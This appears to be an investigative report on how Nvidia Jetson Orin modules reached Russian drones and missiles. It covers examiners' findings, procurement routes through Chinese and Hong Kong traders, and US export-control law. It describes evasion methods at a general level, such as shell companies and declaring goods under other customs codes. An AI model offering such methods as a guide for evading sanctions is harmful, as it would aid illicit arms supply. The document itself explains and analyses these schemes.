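The drone also had a modem with a SIM card from a Ukrainian mobile operator, according to Odessa Journal's *Ukraine exposes Russian V2U drone tech and supply chain*. A Russian pilot could use it to watch the drone's video and steer over Ukraine's phone network. The modem had Russian labels but Chinese parts. Most of the drone's other parts were also Chinese, including the motor, the rangefinder and the solid-state drive. The exceptions included a Sony image sensor, an Intel wireless adapter and a relay from the Irish company TE Connectivity.

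*Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* (Hubina, 2025) quotes HUR as calling the ability to "autonomously search for and select targets" the drone's key feature. The agency's own portal, however, describes automatic targeting only as "possible". That wording probably better reflects what examiners could establish from a captured drone. A V2U with the hardware and software to select a target can still fly with a pilot in charge, as some reportedly did. The V2U is therefore a clear precedent for the Molniya's equipment, but not for an attack in which nobody could intervene.

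#### The four companies

Of the four companies that HUR linked to the V2U, two Russian and two Chinese, UNITED24 Media's *Ukrainian Intelligence Reveals Specifications of Russia's AI-Powered V2U Strike Drone* names three:

- Khimevraziya LLC, a Russian company
- Shenzhen Hi-Link Electronic Co., Ltd., a Chinese company
- Wavetel Technology Limited, also Chinese

UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian government outlet, calls them key suppliers but does not say which parts each supplied. No court has tested HUR's accusation against any of the four, and the press accounts do not connect any of them to the sale of the Jetson. Leetop, whose computer contained the Jetson, is not on the list. It may have sold the A203 to an ordinary reseller without knowing about the drone.

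This limits the list's usefulness for tracing Nvidia's modules. Nvidia might find nothing by asking its distributors about Hi-Link and Wavetel, even if both had supplied other parts of the V2U. Asking Leetop who had bought its A203 computers would be more promising. *At least 300 companies routed $108 million in Nvidia GPUs to Russia* (Morales, 2026) reports that most of the exporters shipped only once, so the four companies may also be a small part of the trade.

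### The Shahed MS001

On 27 June 2025, less than three weeks after publishing its findings on the V2U, GUR released its record of the Orin Nano developer kit from a Shahed-136 variant marked MS001. Russia calls the Shahed-136 the Geran-2.

A factory planning a long production run would normally buy bare modules and mount them on a carrier board of its own design. A developer kit therefore suggests a prototype or a small batch, though the builders may also have used what they could get. Nvidia began selling the Orin Nano kit in 2023, after leaving Russia, so this one can't have come from stock it sold there before the invasion.

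Vladyslav Klochkov, a Ukrainian major general, made the boldest claims about the MS001. He wrote on LinkedIn that the drone identifies targets, selects the most valuable one and adapts if the target moves, and called it "a digital predator". He listed its main equipment as the Jetson, a thermal camera, a satellite receiver that resists jamming, programmable logic chips and a radio modem.

An examiner can check the equipment by opening the drone, but Klochkov's claim that the MS001 ranks targets by value depends on its software. Tom's Hardware, which reported his post, mentions no code or flight records that would support the claim. According to Militarnyi, the Orin compared objects in the video with preloaded models, either to guide the drone in its last stretch or to select a target automatically. The drone also had a radio modem, so an operator may have been able to follow the flight. This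 makes the MS001 a much weaker case of autonomous targeting than Klochkov suggests.

HUR later described the MS-series drones as Iranian-made, according to UNN's *The GUR confirmed Lancet debris during a Russian attack*. If Iranian engineers installed the Nvidia module, it went to Iran first, and investigators looking for a Russian importer would miss the original sale. Nvidia's reply that its modules are "not available in Russia" would then be true but would not explain how the module got into the drone.

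In August 2025 HUR described an unidentified drone with triangular wings that was controlled over mobile networks. DefenseMirror's *Ukraine Discovers Russian Drone Using Mobile Internet for Control* (2025) reports that this drone was marked MS001 and carried a Jetson Orin. The article most likely confuses it with the MS001, the Shahed from June, so the August drone should not count as a separate Nvidia find.

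### The S-71M missile

The S-71M Monochrome is much larger than any of the drones. Russian Su-57 fighters or S-70 Okhotnik combat drones launch it, and it carries a 250-kilogram warhead up to 300 kilometres. Leong describes it as a cross between a cruise missile and a loitering munition, which can circle an area before it attacks.

In its announcement of 12 August 2026, HUR identified the missile's computer only as a Jetson Orin, but the chip is marked TE980M-A1, which Leong matched to the Orin NX 16GB. Nvidia sells the Orin's processor, the T234, in versions with different numbers of working cores and marks them differently.

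Size alone would not have been enough to identify the model, because the Nano and NX modules have the same dimensions. A wrecked module also may not start up, which would prevent investigators from reading the model electronically. The marking identifies the model but not the individual unit, so it would be the same on thousands of other modules. To find the buyer, investigators would need a serial number and the matching sales records.

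Defence Intelligence of Ukraine (HUR) wrote in *Nvidia Jetson microcomputer found in russia's new Monochrome missile* (2026) that the module "may indicate" the use of artificial intelligence. It did not describe any software, say what the module did or claim that the missile selects its own targets. Jackson notes that one defence outlet reports terminal guidance and that HUR has not publicly confirmed the module's full role.

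Terminal guidance is the most plausible explanation. Russia is unlikely to launch an expensive missile from a fighter without a target already chosen, and a camera with an Orin could correct the missile's aim if Ukraine jammed the satellite signal. If the missile can circle and wait, software that searches for targets would also be useful, but no published evidence shows that the missile has any.

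HUR's release also mentions 35 newly identified components from several weapons, though OODA Loop attributes all 35 to the missile. The components included parts of a radar-hunting seeker from a Geran-2, a Chinese camera from a Geran-4 and parts of the seeker from a Kinzhal, a Russian ballistic missile launched from aircraft.

### Nine records

War & Sanctions' *Foreign components in weapons* listed 6,377 components and 214 weapons after its update of 13 November 2026, matching Jackson's totals. The nine Nvidia records come from his own search and cover the Lancet, the V2U, the Shahed-136, the S-71M, Zala reconnaissance drones, the Zala T-20 and a drone called the Klyn. He does not give the Nvidia model or its role for the last three.

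Each record describes a type of part that examiners found in a type of weapon. The MS001's developer kit has one record, and HUR would have no reason to add more if Ukraine shot down another fifty Shaheds with the same kit. A single drone can also produce several records if examiners list a module and another Nvidia chip separately.

Nvidia parts make up a tiny share of the component records. But if each record belongs to one weapon entry, the seven kinds of weapon with Nvidia parts account for seven to nine of the 214 entries, or about 3 to 4%. The share of entries is more informative about autonomy, since a drone may contain dozens of ordinary chips but needs only one computer to process its video. Neither figure shows what share of the weapons Russia launches contain an Nvidia part. To measure that, Ukraine would have to examine a representative sample of wrecks and publish its findings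 for all of them, including those without Nvidia parts.

The dates of the records don't reliably show when Russia began using a part. HUR can publish only what someone has recovered and examined, so Russia may have been using a part long before HUR published a record of it.

### How early the warnings came

The first public warning came in March 2023 with the dismantled Lancet. The Kyiv School of Economics (2023) urged governments to tighten export controls because of the foreign parts in Lancets, Shaheds and Orlan-10 reconnaissance drones. Faragasso, whose latest sources date from December 2023, specifically named Nvidia's modules. He wanted manufacturers to sell critical parts directly, stop exporting some of them to China, and make their distributors check buyers and end uses more closely.

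More than two years before the Zaporizhzhia strike, the United States had sanctioned ZALA Aero, and Faragasso reports that Albatross was under US sanctions too. Both Russian companies were known to want Jetsons, but the sanctions do not prove that officials were worried about those computers in particular.

In 2023, Nvidia could reasonably have answered that one old module in a captured drone did not show that its products were still reaching Russia. It could no longer reasonably say this after June 2025, when HUR published two Orin finds within three weeks, one of them a kit too new to be left over from legal sales in Russia. The missile find does not support the claim that Nvidia had early warning, because HUR announced it five weeks after the strike. Nvidia's critics therefore have their strongest case when they ask what the company did in the year between the June 2025 finds and the deaths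 in Zaporizhzhia.

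## How the modules could have reached Russia

Nobody has publicly established how the Jetson Orins in the Molniyas reached Russia. The published accounts give no serial number, invoice or seller, and Jackson notes that few people have tried to trace the parts in these weapons. The trade in similar goods is much better documented. Customs records list Nvidia products, including Jetsons, that entered Russia through trading companies. US court files describe how Russian buyers obtained comparable electronics from sellers who thought they were selling to someone else.

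### From Nvidia to the drone's builder

A module is probably sold several times before it reaches a Russian drone. Each seller knows its own customer but usually knows little about later buyers.

Nvidia sells modules to an authorised distributor, a wholesaler with a contract to sell its products, and knows the model, quantity and date of each sale. The distributor supplies robot makers, resellers and firms that build carrier boards. For a large order, the distributor will normally have the customer's company name, delivery address and stated use. It can check these, but has to take the customer's word for what happens to the goods afterwards.

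A board maker builds the module into a different product. Leetop, whose computer HUR found in the V2U, sells a finished machine under its own name and model number. Such a firm looks to Nvidia's distributor like an ordinary industrial customer with a steady need for modules. Its customers may be shops or other traders, and a customs form for the machine may not mention Nvidia.

The next buyer is typically a trading company in mainland China or Hong Kong. It orders the goods as if for local use, then sends them to Russia. It is often the first company in the chain that necessarily knows their destination, though it may not know they are for a drone.

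Such a company can be hard to identify even from its invoice. In an investigation with The Insider, Nordsint (2026) corresponded with a Chinese vendor of optical fibre for drones. The vendor sent identical invoices stamped by two companies, one of them a textile exporter, and said that both had the same owner. The investigators could not confirm this, and the other company does not appear in their Russian customs data for 2024 and 2025.

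The importer named on a Russian customs form may also be acting for someone else. In the server parts trade, The Insider found that shell companies with no website or phone number were shipping to mid-sized Russian resellers, and that the final customers were often much bigger firms. A drone maker supplied through a similar chain would know what the module was for but might never learn who sold it abroad.

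### What customs records show

Researchers trace this trade mainly through records of individual shipments. A record typically names the company that sent the goods and the Russian importer, and gives a value and a short product description. A search for "Nvidia" or "Jetson" therefore finds only the shipments whose descriptions include those words.

The best-known figures come from a dataset held by C4ADS, a global security non-profit in Washington. Reuters published them in July 2024, in a report carried by The Standard as *Illicit chip flows to Russia seen slowing*. Between August and December 2023, more than 200 firms registered in Hong Kong shipped nearly $2 billion of goods to Russian buyers. About $750 million of this was on the Common High Priority List, the US and EU list of goods that Russia is most likely to use in its war. Hong Kong shippers sent $17.6 million of Nvidia products,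 after trading them in countries including China, Taiwan, Turkey, Thailand, Serbia and the United Arab Emirates.

Those products included Jetson TX2 systems, the older model that Ukrainians had found in a Lancet. Reuters did not say how many TX2 systems there were, what they cost or who imported them. Most of the $17.6 million may have been for graphics cards or data-centre equipment, so the figure can't be taken as the value of Russia's drone computers.

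Malachor Electronics, whose address was a secretarial office in Hong Kong's business district, sent two shipments worth $1.58 million and $1.21 million to Lotos, a Moscow firm. Together they made up about 16% of the total. Reporters who visited other senders found closed offices. One company's address was a mouldy room stacked with hundreds of letters from the companies registry.

When asked about these shipments, Nvidia gave the same answer about second-hand Jetsons that it repeated in 2026. That explanation does not fit the Lotos shipments well, because a trader is unlikely to assemble a million-dollar consignment from used equipment. However, there is no evidence that the Lotos shipments contained Jetsons, so the ones in the drones could still have been second-hand.

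Chinese companies were already sending Jetson Orin modules to Russia by the end of 2023. *Chinese Export of Restricted High Priority Battlefield Items to Russia*, a study by the Institute for Science and International Security, covers more than 295,000 trade records from May 2022 to the end of 2023, limited to four customs codes for integrated circuits. Chinese companies sent Russia $1.5 billion worth of these goods. The 50 largest Russian importers accounted for $677 million, and the product descriptions for their shipments include Jetson Orin modules. The study does not give the number of modules or name their buyer. Those shipments came at least two and a half years before the strike on Zaporizhzhia, so the modules in the Molniyas probably came from later ones.

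Fifteen of the 50 importers were under sanctions when the institute wrote. Governments sanctioned six of them only after the period the records cover. Of the other nine, two stopped importing these goods, and seven bought more than $35 million worth after the sanctions.

The newest figures come from customs data analysed by the Finnish public broadcaster Yle, which published its findings on 5 December 2026. Russian companies had bought more than €100 million worth of Nvidia products through more than 300 companies since February 2022, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Russia purchased more than €100 million worth of Nvidia chips* (2026). Most of the sellers were registered in China, and the US or EU has since sanctioned about 80 of the sellers (NEWSru.co.il's *Yle* (2026)). Nvidia did not answer Yle's question about how its products keep reaching Russia.

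Two of the companies, Luminor and Finnlife, were Finnish. Luminor, a logistics firm, sent Nvidia chips at least once to Mayak, a St Petersburg company under EU sanctions. Finnish prosecutors have charged Luminor's chief executive with violating sanctions, which he denies. Finnlife appears as the delivery agent for a shipment of Nvidia computer equipment to Mayak. nra.lv's *"Nvidia" komponenti nonāk Krievijā, neskatoties uz sankcijām, tostarp no Somijas* (2026) reports that the shipment came from Türkiye. Finnlife's owner says that EU customs authorities cleared everything the company carried and that the goods were not on sanctions lists.

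The accounts of Yle's findings do not distinguish Jetsons from Nvidia's other products, so "computer equipment" could mean an Orin developer kit or an office graphics card.

### What the records miss

The Reuters and Yle totals are hard to reconcile. Hong Kong shippers alone sent Russia about $3.5 million of Nvidia products a month in late 2023. At that rate, Russia would have bought about $200 million worth from Hong Kong between February 2022 and December 2026, nearly twice Yle's total for imports from all countries.

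Some of the difference may reflect a real decline. A US Commerce Department official told Reuters that shipments of high-priority goods through Hong Kong fell 28% in the first five months of 2024, and those through mainland China fell 19%. The Insider's *Tightening loopholes* counted $7.7 billion of industrial imports with possible military uses in 2024, down from $11 billion in 2023. Imports of some categories of electronics fell tenfold.

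The Insider's *Covering their trail* reports that Russian customs data for 2025 omit 180 categories of high-tech goods that earlier data covered, mainly in electronics and industrial manufacturing. The importers were still in business, so the authorities had most likely stopped recording these shipments to protect suppliers from sanctions. A builder preparing for tests in May 2026 would probably have bought the Molniyas' modules in 2025 or 2026, so the shipment may be missing from any data journalists can get.

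Official figures were unreliable even before that. According to Tom's Hardware's *Intel and AMD imports in Russia fell by up to 95%*, Russia's customs service recorded imports of 537,000 Intel and AMD processors in 2023 but only about 37,000 in 2024. Rikor, a single Russian computer maker, says it bought more than 120,000 processors that year. Executives said importers often declare processors as part of a broader category of goods, or ship them through other countries under a different description, Notebookcheck reports. A Jetson is easy to hide this way because it is a small computer. If a trader declares it as a computer, it falls outside the four codes that the institute searched.

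A brand search also misses Nvidia chips inside other companies' machines. In *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (2026), Kateryna Bondar, the researcher who commented on the Zaporizhzhia strike, writes that India sent Russia servers containing $300 million worth of Nvidia chips and other advanced components. Yle's total is so much smaller that it probably leaves out most of those servers. It would also leave out a computer like Leetop's if the paperwork gave only Leetop's name.

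The Insider's study of the 2024 data would also have missed small orders, because it left out shipments from China worth $20,000 or less. At the list price of the time, a trader could have sent 66 Orin Nano 8GB modules in one parcel within that limit, which could be enough for a whole test programme.

*How (and How Many) Western Chips are Getting to Russia?* compares the exports that countries report to the United Nations with Russia's import data. By the UN figures, Russia received only a third to a half as many of the most sensitive electronics in 2022 and 2023 as before the invasion, but Russian customs data show imports rising after March 2022, mostly from Hong Kong and China. The Russian data for those years are probably more accurate, because exporters have more reason than importers to hide such sales.

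For these reasons, the published totals are best read as minimums. They are good evidence that a route exists, but they only weakly indicate how much passes along it.

### How buyers deceived sellers

None of the prosecutions described below involves a Jetson. Recent US cases over Nvidia products have mostly concerned data-centre chips, chiefly for China. The largest that Fortune (2026) describes is an alleged $2.5 billion scheme to send servers to China through a sham company in South-East Asia. The accused, a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, has pleaded not guilty. Cases about ordinary electronics for Russian weapons are more useful here, because those parts are about as cheap and easy to post as a Jetson.

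Nikolay Grigorev lived in Brooklyn and controlled a company whose accounts received about $273,000 from a Russian firm, iLogic, between October 2021 and February 2022. Almost all of it went to a Brooklyn electronics distributor or to pay off his credit cards, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. The distributor therefore had a local customer and did not deal directly with the foreign buyer. Grigorev later admitted conspiring to ship electronics to companies affiliated with the Russian military, according to the department's *New York Man Pleads Guilty to Conspiracy to Unlawfully Export Dual-Use Electronics*.

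The institute's trade data include a company spelled SMT-AILOGIK, which is almost certainly iLogic. The United States sanctioned iLogic on 19 May 2023. Between June and October, the company did more than $5 million worth of business with Chinese suppliers, about 18 times the amount it had sent to Brooklyn. It may already have been buying from China before it lost its American supplier, but the loss clearly did not put it out of business.

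Other cases involve longer chains. A U.S. Department of Justice indictment (2024) alleges that Arthur Petrov and two others used shell companies to buy large quantities of microelectronics from US distributors for Electrocom VPK, which supplies Russian weapons makers. They allegedly hid from the distributors that the parts were going to Russia. Ukrainians had recovered the same types of component from guided missiles and drones. Denis Postovoy allegedly bought drone electronics through companies in Russia, Hong Kong and elsewhere, according to DRONELIFE. The trade-data company Sayari describes an indictment of a Russian living in Hong Kong who allegedly used three shell companies to buy American microdisplays.

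Hong Kong is a convenient place to route the modules through because anyone can set up a company there quickly, and its government enforces UN sanctions but not American or European ones. StateWatch's *Hong Kong and Sanctions Evasion* (2026) counted 55 Hong Kong companies that sent Russia at least $55 million worth of sanctioned critical goods between the start of 2024 and February 2025. People from Russia or other former Soviet states had founded more than a fifth of them. So an intermediary that appears to be Chinese is sometimes owned by the Russian buyer.

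American microelectronics have also reached Russia through Türkiye. In October 2024 the United States sanctioned New Way, a Turkish company that Russian military intelligence had used to ship them (U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Takes Aim at Third-Country Sanctions Evaders and Russian Producers* (2024)). US sanctions also cover traders that sell other firms' products. The US State Department's *Fact Sheet* (2025) names a Chinese trading company that sold Russian firms more than $900,000 worth of high-priority goods, including aircraft engines made by another Chinese company.

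These files give a lopsided picture of the trade, because American prosecutors find out about schemes that involve American distributors, banks or residents, and they describe the ones that failed. A Russian who buys an Orin from a shop in Shenzhen and pays in yuan leaves them much less evidence. The Molniyas' modules may well have come this way, in which case there may never be a court file on them.

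### How much Russia depends on foreign computers

Bondar's report, which the Center for Strategic and International Studies published in April 2026, examines where Russia gets the electronics for autonomous drones. From HUR's database, which then held more than 5,350 components, she selected the drone parts that could support AI: 465 processors, 122 memory units and 118 sensors. Companies headquartered in the United States made about 57% of the processors, 69% of the memory and 38% of the sensors. Chinese companies made less than 9% of the 705 parts.

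Bondar's 57% is the American share of all processors that could in theory support AI, not just of computers that can run an object detector at video speed. More than a fifth of the processors came from Switzerland, probably because STMicroelectronics, which makes huge numbers of simple control chips, has its headquarters there. Nvidia is prominent in the much smaller group that can run a detector at video speed. Bondar's examples include a Jetson TX2 from a ZALA 421-16E, a reconnaissance drone.

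China matters more as a seller of chips than as a maker. Bondar calls it the main conduit for critical chips since 2022, when direct exports from Western countries fell sharply and shipments from China and Hong Kong rose. These shipments can include American modules sold by Chinese traders.

It is less clear whether Russia needs Nvidia's modules or just prefers them. Bondar writes that graphics processors are the most effective hardware for real-time AI, and that other processors can often run the same programs, but more slowly or less well. A small object-detection program would use only a fraction of an Orin Nano's capacity, so a slower computer might have been enough to find a propane tank. The builders may have chosen the Orin because it was easy to buy and programmers already knew how to use it. If so, they could replace it with some months of work.

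Russia also imports the larger computers on which developers train neural networks. RBC-Ukraine cites an investigation by Gamers Nexus, a YouTube channel about computer hardware, which found that Nvidia's H100 and H200 data-centre chips had reached Russia through Chinese shell companies. Developers could therefore have used Nvidia chips to train the network in a Molniya as well as to run it, though nobody has shown where they trained it.

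### What "Made in China" means

The stamp on the circuit board in Zaporizhzhia shows where the board was made but doesn't identify the seller. Bondar's count is based on where the maker is headquartered, so a Jetson module with the same stamp would be counted as American.

Buyers outside China also receive Chinese-made Orins. Buyers in China may be somewhat more likely to get one, so the "Made in China" stamp might make a Chinese seller slightly more probable. The customs data are a much better reason to suspect a Chinese trader, and they don't depend on where the modules were made.

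The published descriptions mention only the stamp, but the carrier board's brand and model number would be more useful. Nvidia's own developer-kit board would suggest that someone bought a kit, perhaps from an ordinary shop. A board from Leetop or another Chinese firm would suggest a purchase in China, especially if that firm sells little abroad. An unbranded board that fitted the Molniya exactly would point to planned mass production. Anyone who has the wreckage could check this in a few minutes.

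### Which route fits the Molniyas

The table sets the possible routes against what is known about the drones.

| Route | Documented case | Fit with the Molniyas |
|---|---|---|
| New modules through a trader in China or Hong Kong | Orins in Chinese exports to Russia by the end of 2023 | Good, for small or large orders |
| Finished computer from a Chinese board maker | Leetop computer in the V2U | Good, if the carrier board is a Chinese brand |
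| Front company that buys from a US or European distributor | Grigorev, for other electronics | Possible, but riskier than buying in China |
| Used modules or single purchases from shops | None for an Orin | Possible for a few dozen drones |
| Stock left in Russia from before the invasion | None for an Orin | Very poor, since the Nano and NX came out in 2023 |
| Through Iran | Possibly the Shahed MS001 | Poor, since Russia builds the Molniya itself |

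Small purchases are more plausible for the Molniya than for most weapons because of how it was developed. According to Bondar, civilian engineers and volunteers developed the drone at "garage" level, and the state financed and mass-produced it once it had worked in combat. Engineers like these tend to buy whatever they can get quickly, and they may not have had to order from abroad. Tom's Hardware's *Shipments of advanced processors to Russia reportedly drop 20%* notes that Nvidia's top gaming graphics card was openly on sale in Russia in 2024, more than two years after the company stopped selling there. Nvidia's statement that Jetsons are "not available in Russia" may therefore be true only of its own sales.

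A programme that began this way would need a steadier source if the army wanted autonomous Molniyas in large numbers. A trading company could supply a few hundred modules of the same version at a time, so the builders would not have to adapt their software to different versions. Most likely, the first prototypes used modules from several small purchases, and later modules came through a trader in China or Hong Kong. Finding modules with close serial numbers in several wrecks would be good evidence of a single large order.

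Sources disagree on the date of the module in the S-71M missile. Press reports of HUR's findings date it to March 2025, while Leong writes that markings show the processor was packaged as recently as October 2025. Chipmakers often print the year followed by the week, so a code such as 2510 would mean early March but could easily be misread as October. This is only a guess at why the dates differ. The later date would leave even less time for a first owner to use the module and resell it.

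## What export law forbids and who breaks it

A Jetson Orin that reaches Russia through a trader in Hong Kong or Shenzhen has probably been sold legally at least once on the way. Some press coverage suggests that the whole journey was legal. Leong wrote that US rules do not typically bar low-power hardware sold off the shelf. According to the summary line of *Nvidia Jetson chip found in Russian cruise missile, Ukraine claims* (Shilov, 2026), AI accelerators are export controlled but hardware for running AI models locally is not.

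Both descriptions fit the US rules on advanced AI chips, which depend on performance and mostly concern data-centre processors. The United States also has separate rules for exports to Russia, which apply because of the destination and cover much less advanced goods. Those rules make it illegal to send an Orin to Russia without a licence, whatever its performance.

### The performance test for AI chips

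Both sets of rules belong to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which BIS administers. The EAR list goods by Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), and advanced AI chips come under ECCN 3A090. *The Commerce Control List*, in the US government's online edition of its regulations (eCFR), gives the wording in force on 12 August 2026.

The entry rates a chip by its "total processing performance" (TPP):

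TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of trillions of multiply-and-add steps the chip can do per second. Each step contains two operations, so 2 × MacTOPS is the same as ordinary TOPS. The bit length is the size of the numbers the chip multiplies. For the Orin NX 16GB, which Nvidia advertises at 157 TOPS with eight-bit numbers, this gives

157 × 8 = 1,256.

This is too high, because the regulation tells exporters to leave sparsity out and use the dense figure, which is 78 TOPS:

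78 × 8 = 624.

Switching to 16-bit numbers would not raise the result, since the GPU then does about half as many operations per second. The same calculation for other Orins gives:

| Module | TPP from advertised TOPS | TPP from dense TOPS |
|---|---|---|
| Orin Nano 4GB | 272 | 136 |
| Orin Nano 8GB | 536 | 264 |
| Orin NX 16GB | 1,256 | 624 |
| AGX Orin 64GB | 2,200 | 1,104 |

ECCN 3A090 also uses "performance density", which is the TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. It covers processors in these ranges:

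- TPP of 4,800 or more, at any density
- TPP of 1,600 or more, with a density of at least 3.2
- TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800, with a density of at least 1.6

The second and third ranges apply only to chips designed or marketed for data centres. Other chips are exempt unless their TPP reaches 4,800.

No Orin comes close to being a controlled AI chip. The Orin NX would need more than two and a half times its dense performance to reach the lowest threshold, 1,600, and nearly eight times to reach 4,800. The AGX Orin 64GB would pass 1,600 if the calculation wrongly included sparsity, but it would still be exempt because Nvidia sells it for robots.

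The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) changed its rules on advanced chips on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the new rule restores earlier licence requirements for several groups of countries and adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. The summary in BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) lists changes for data centres, destinations and chip factories, but no new performance thresholds. EconoTimes' *U.S. Weighs New Export Controls on Nvidia’s Jetson Robotics Chips* (2026) reports that officials were also considering rules for Jetsons, but had not decided which models to cover, if any.

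### The licence requirement for Russia

The main US rule on exports to Russia is section 746.8 of the EAR, which eCFR's *Sanctions against Russia and Belarus* reproduces as it stood on 20 July 2026. Anyone who sends an item with any ECCN to Russia needs a licence if the item is "subject to the EAR", meaning that US export law covers it.

The licence requirement covers exports from the United States, re-exports from other countries, and transfers inside Russia. A Moscow shop therefore needs a US licence to sell an Orin to a drone builder in the same city. Russian shops are unlikely to apply for one, but the rule gives the United States a legal basis for punishing those that sell without it.

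For the many ordinary goods that have no ECCN, the rule relies on lists of customs codes. Since May 2023 these lists have covered all of chapters 84 and 85 of the customs tariff, which include most machinery and electronics. According to JD Supra's *Current State of U.S. Export Controls*, BIS added 94 codes in January 2024, some for aircraft, spacecraft and related parts. A rule on govinfo added another 522 codes in June 2024 to weaken the industries that support Russia's war. Another list covers luxury goods.

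BIS normally refuses licence applications, but it considers some case by case, such as those involving medical goods, flight safety or companies closing their Russian operations. The rule also has exceptions, including ones for reporters' equipment and travellers' baggage, but none is intended for traders supplying weapons workshops.

The military end-use rule, section 744.21, overlaps with this. It forbids anyone to send an item to Russia without a licence if they know it is meant, even in part, for the Russian military or for making weapons. According to CustomsMobile, the rule generally covers everything subject to the EAR. It therefore also applies to unlisted goods, perhaps including the plywood for a Molniya's wings. An Orin already needs a licence because of its ECCN, so the military rule mainly removes exemptions and makes the offence more serious.

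### Modules made outside the United States

US law can cover the modules in the drones even though they may have been made in China and may never have passed through the United States. Akin Gump's *US Government Clarifies, Reorganizes, and Renames Descriptions* lists three ways an item can be covered: it is of US origin, it was exported from or through the United States, or it was made abroad with more than a minimal amount of controlled US content.

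The foreign direct product rule extends US export controls to certain foreign goods made directly from controlled US technology or software, or made in a factory whose essential equipment came from such technology. Nearly every modern chip fits that description, because chip designers use American software and chip factories use American machines. Nvidia also designs the Orin largely in the United States. A module stamped "Made in China" is therefore very likely still subject to US export law.

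In 2023 Seagate agreed to pay BIS $300 million for supplying the Chinese company Huawei with hard drives made outside the United States. The case involved a different version of this rule, but it shows that manufacturing abroad gives little protection to a firm within reach of US enforcement.

A stricter version of the rule covers the Russian military and the companies that buy for it. According to BakerHostetler's *Current State of U.S. Export Controls* (2025), BIS extended it in August 2024 to Russian and Belarusian procurement entities in third countries. Delivering goods to such a buyer's office in Hong Kong can therefore be illegal even before they are sent on to Russia. BIS denies all licence applications under this version, and the ordinary exceptions do not apply.

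The foreign direct product rules for Russia exempt exporters in countries that have promised similar controls of their own, including the EU states and Japan. Those exporters have to follow their own countries' laws instead. The exemption does not cover exporters in China, Hong Kong or Türkiye.

### How Nvidia classifies the Orin

Distributors list the Orin NX under ECCN 5A992.c, which covers mass-market products that contain encryption. Arrow's *NVIDIA Jetson Orin NX 16GB* gives this number for the version found in the S-71M missile, and Farnell gives it for the 8GB version. Many ordinary computers fall under the same entry, because almost any modern computer can encrypt data.

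Nvidia's *Export Regulations* page lets users look up the export classifications of its products. The company provides them for information only, without a warranty, and makes users responsible for following the law. In *Jetson ECCN codes*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, a user asked about an older module, the AGX Xavier Industrial. The reply gave its classification as 5A992.c and suggested checking distributors' websites for other products. A reply in another thread, *AGX Xavier and Orin Export Information*, says Orin modules do not fall under ITAR, the separate US rules for arms.

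The classification lends some legal support to Nvidia's phrase "consumer-grade", because it is meant for products on general sale. Only anti-terrorism controls apply to most countries under this entry, so a Chinese university or robot maker can normally buy an Orin without a US licence. The processor by itself is fast enough to fall under another low-level entry, 3A991, which covers chips of 8 TOPS or more and carries the same controls.

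Exporting to Russia under either number requires a licence. The exemption for products under 5A992.c covers only a few civil users, such as Russian subsidiaries of companies from the United States and certain allied countries, and those countries' embassies. It does not cover Russian drone builders. If the classification were wrong and the Orin had no ECCN, its customs code would still bring it under the rules for industrial goods.

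### The Common High Priority List

The United States drew up the Common High Priority List with the EU, Japan and the United Kingdom. It consists of six-digit customs codes, sorted into tiers by importance. BakerHostetler's *Current State of U.S. Export Controls* (2023) counted 45 codes in October 2023, and a revision in February 2024 brought the total to 50. The paper stressed that the list imposes no additional controls. Companies and banks can use it to identify shipments that deserve a closer look.

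Arrow and Farnell give the Orin NX modules described above the code 8471.50, for computer processing units, which is one of the 50 on the list. But Arrow's *NVIDIA Jetson Orin NX 8GB*, a page for a now obsolete part, gives 8473.30, for computer parts and accessories, which is not on the list. The modules would work equally well in a drone, and all of them need a licence for export to Russia, but a bank or distributor that screens only for the listed codes would miss the obsolete one.

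### Knowledge and red flags

Anyone who sends an Orin to Russia without a licence breaks the rule, even if they have never heard of it, because BIS can impose civil penalties without proving intent or knowledge. The case against a seller further back in the supply chain usually depends on what the seller knew. Nvidia can lawfully sell a module to a robot maker in China, but if it knows that the buyer will only pass the module on to Russia, US law treats the sale as an export to Russia.

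The EAR defines "knowledge" of a fact broadly, to include "awareness of a high probability of its existence or future occurrence" as well as certainty. A court or BIS can infer this awareness from evidence that someone consciously disregarded facts or deliberately avoided learning them, for example by telling sales colleagues not to ask where an order is going.

Under BIS's "Know Your Customer" guidance, which is part of the EAR, a seller that sees nothing suspicious may generally rely on what the customer says. If there is a red flag, meaning a sign that the goods may be going to a forbidden place or use, the seller has to make inquiries. If these don't resolve the concern, it should drop the sale or submit the facts to BIS. The guidance's examples of red flags include a product that does not fit the buyer's business, a customer who is evasive about the end use, and a freight forwarder listed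 as the final destination.

Suppose a trading company founded in Hong Kong in 2023 orders 300 Orin NX modules. It has no engineers or products, declines technical support, and wants delivery to a forwarder's warehouse. Each of these facts may have an innocent explanation, but together they oblige the distributor to ask who will use the modules, and "for resale" is a poor answer. A robotics student who orders one developer kit raises no red flag, even if the student later sells it to someone who takes it to Russia.

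Whether Nvidia has broken export law depends on what it knew about a particular transaction, so reports of Orins in Russian weapons do not by themselves put it in breach. The reports would matter if an order came from a company that HUR had named, since Nvidia or its distributor would then have had a specific warning. The negligence claims in Dallas also depend on what a seller should have known, but they are based on a general duty of care, so a company might comply with export law and still lose such a case.

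### Who may do what

| Party | What US law ordinarily allows | What would break it |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Sales to civilian buyers in most countries | Shipping to Russia without a licence, or selling elsewhere with knowledge that the module will go there |
| Authorised distributor | The same | The same, including going ahead despite unresolved red flags |
| Chinese reseller | Sales to civilian users in China | Sending a module to Russia without a licence, or knowingly supplying someone who will |
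| Russian importer | Almost nothing without a licence | Ordering, receiving or reselling a module that it knows someone exported illegally |

No published evidence shows that Nvidia or any of its authorised distributors broke export law. The most likely offender is whoever sent the Molniya drones' modules into Russia, because they almost certainly knew the destination.

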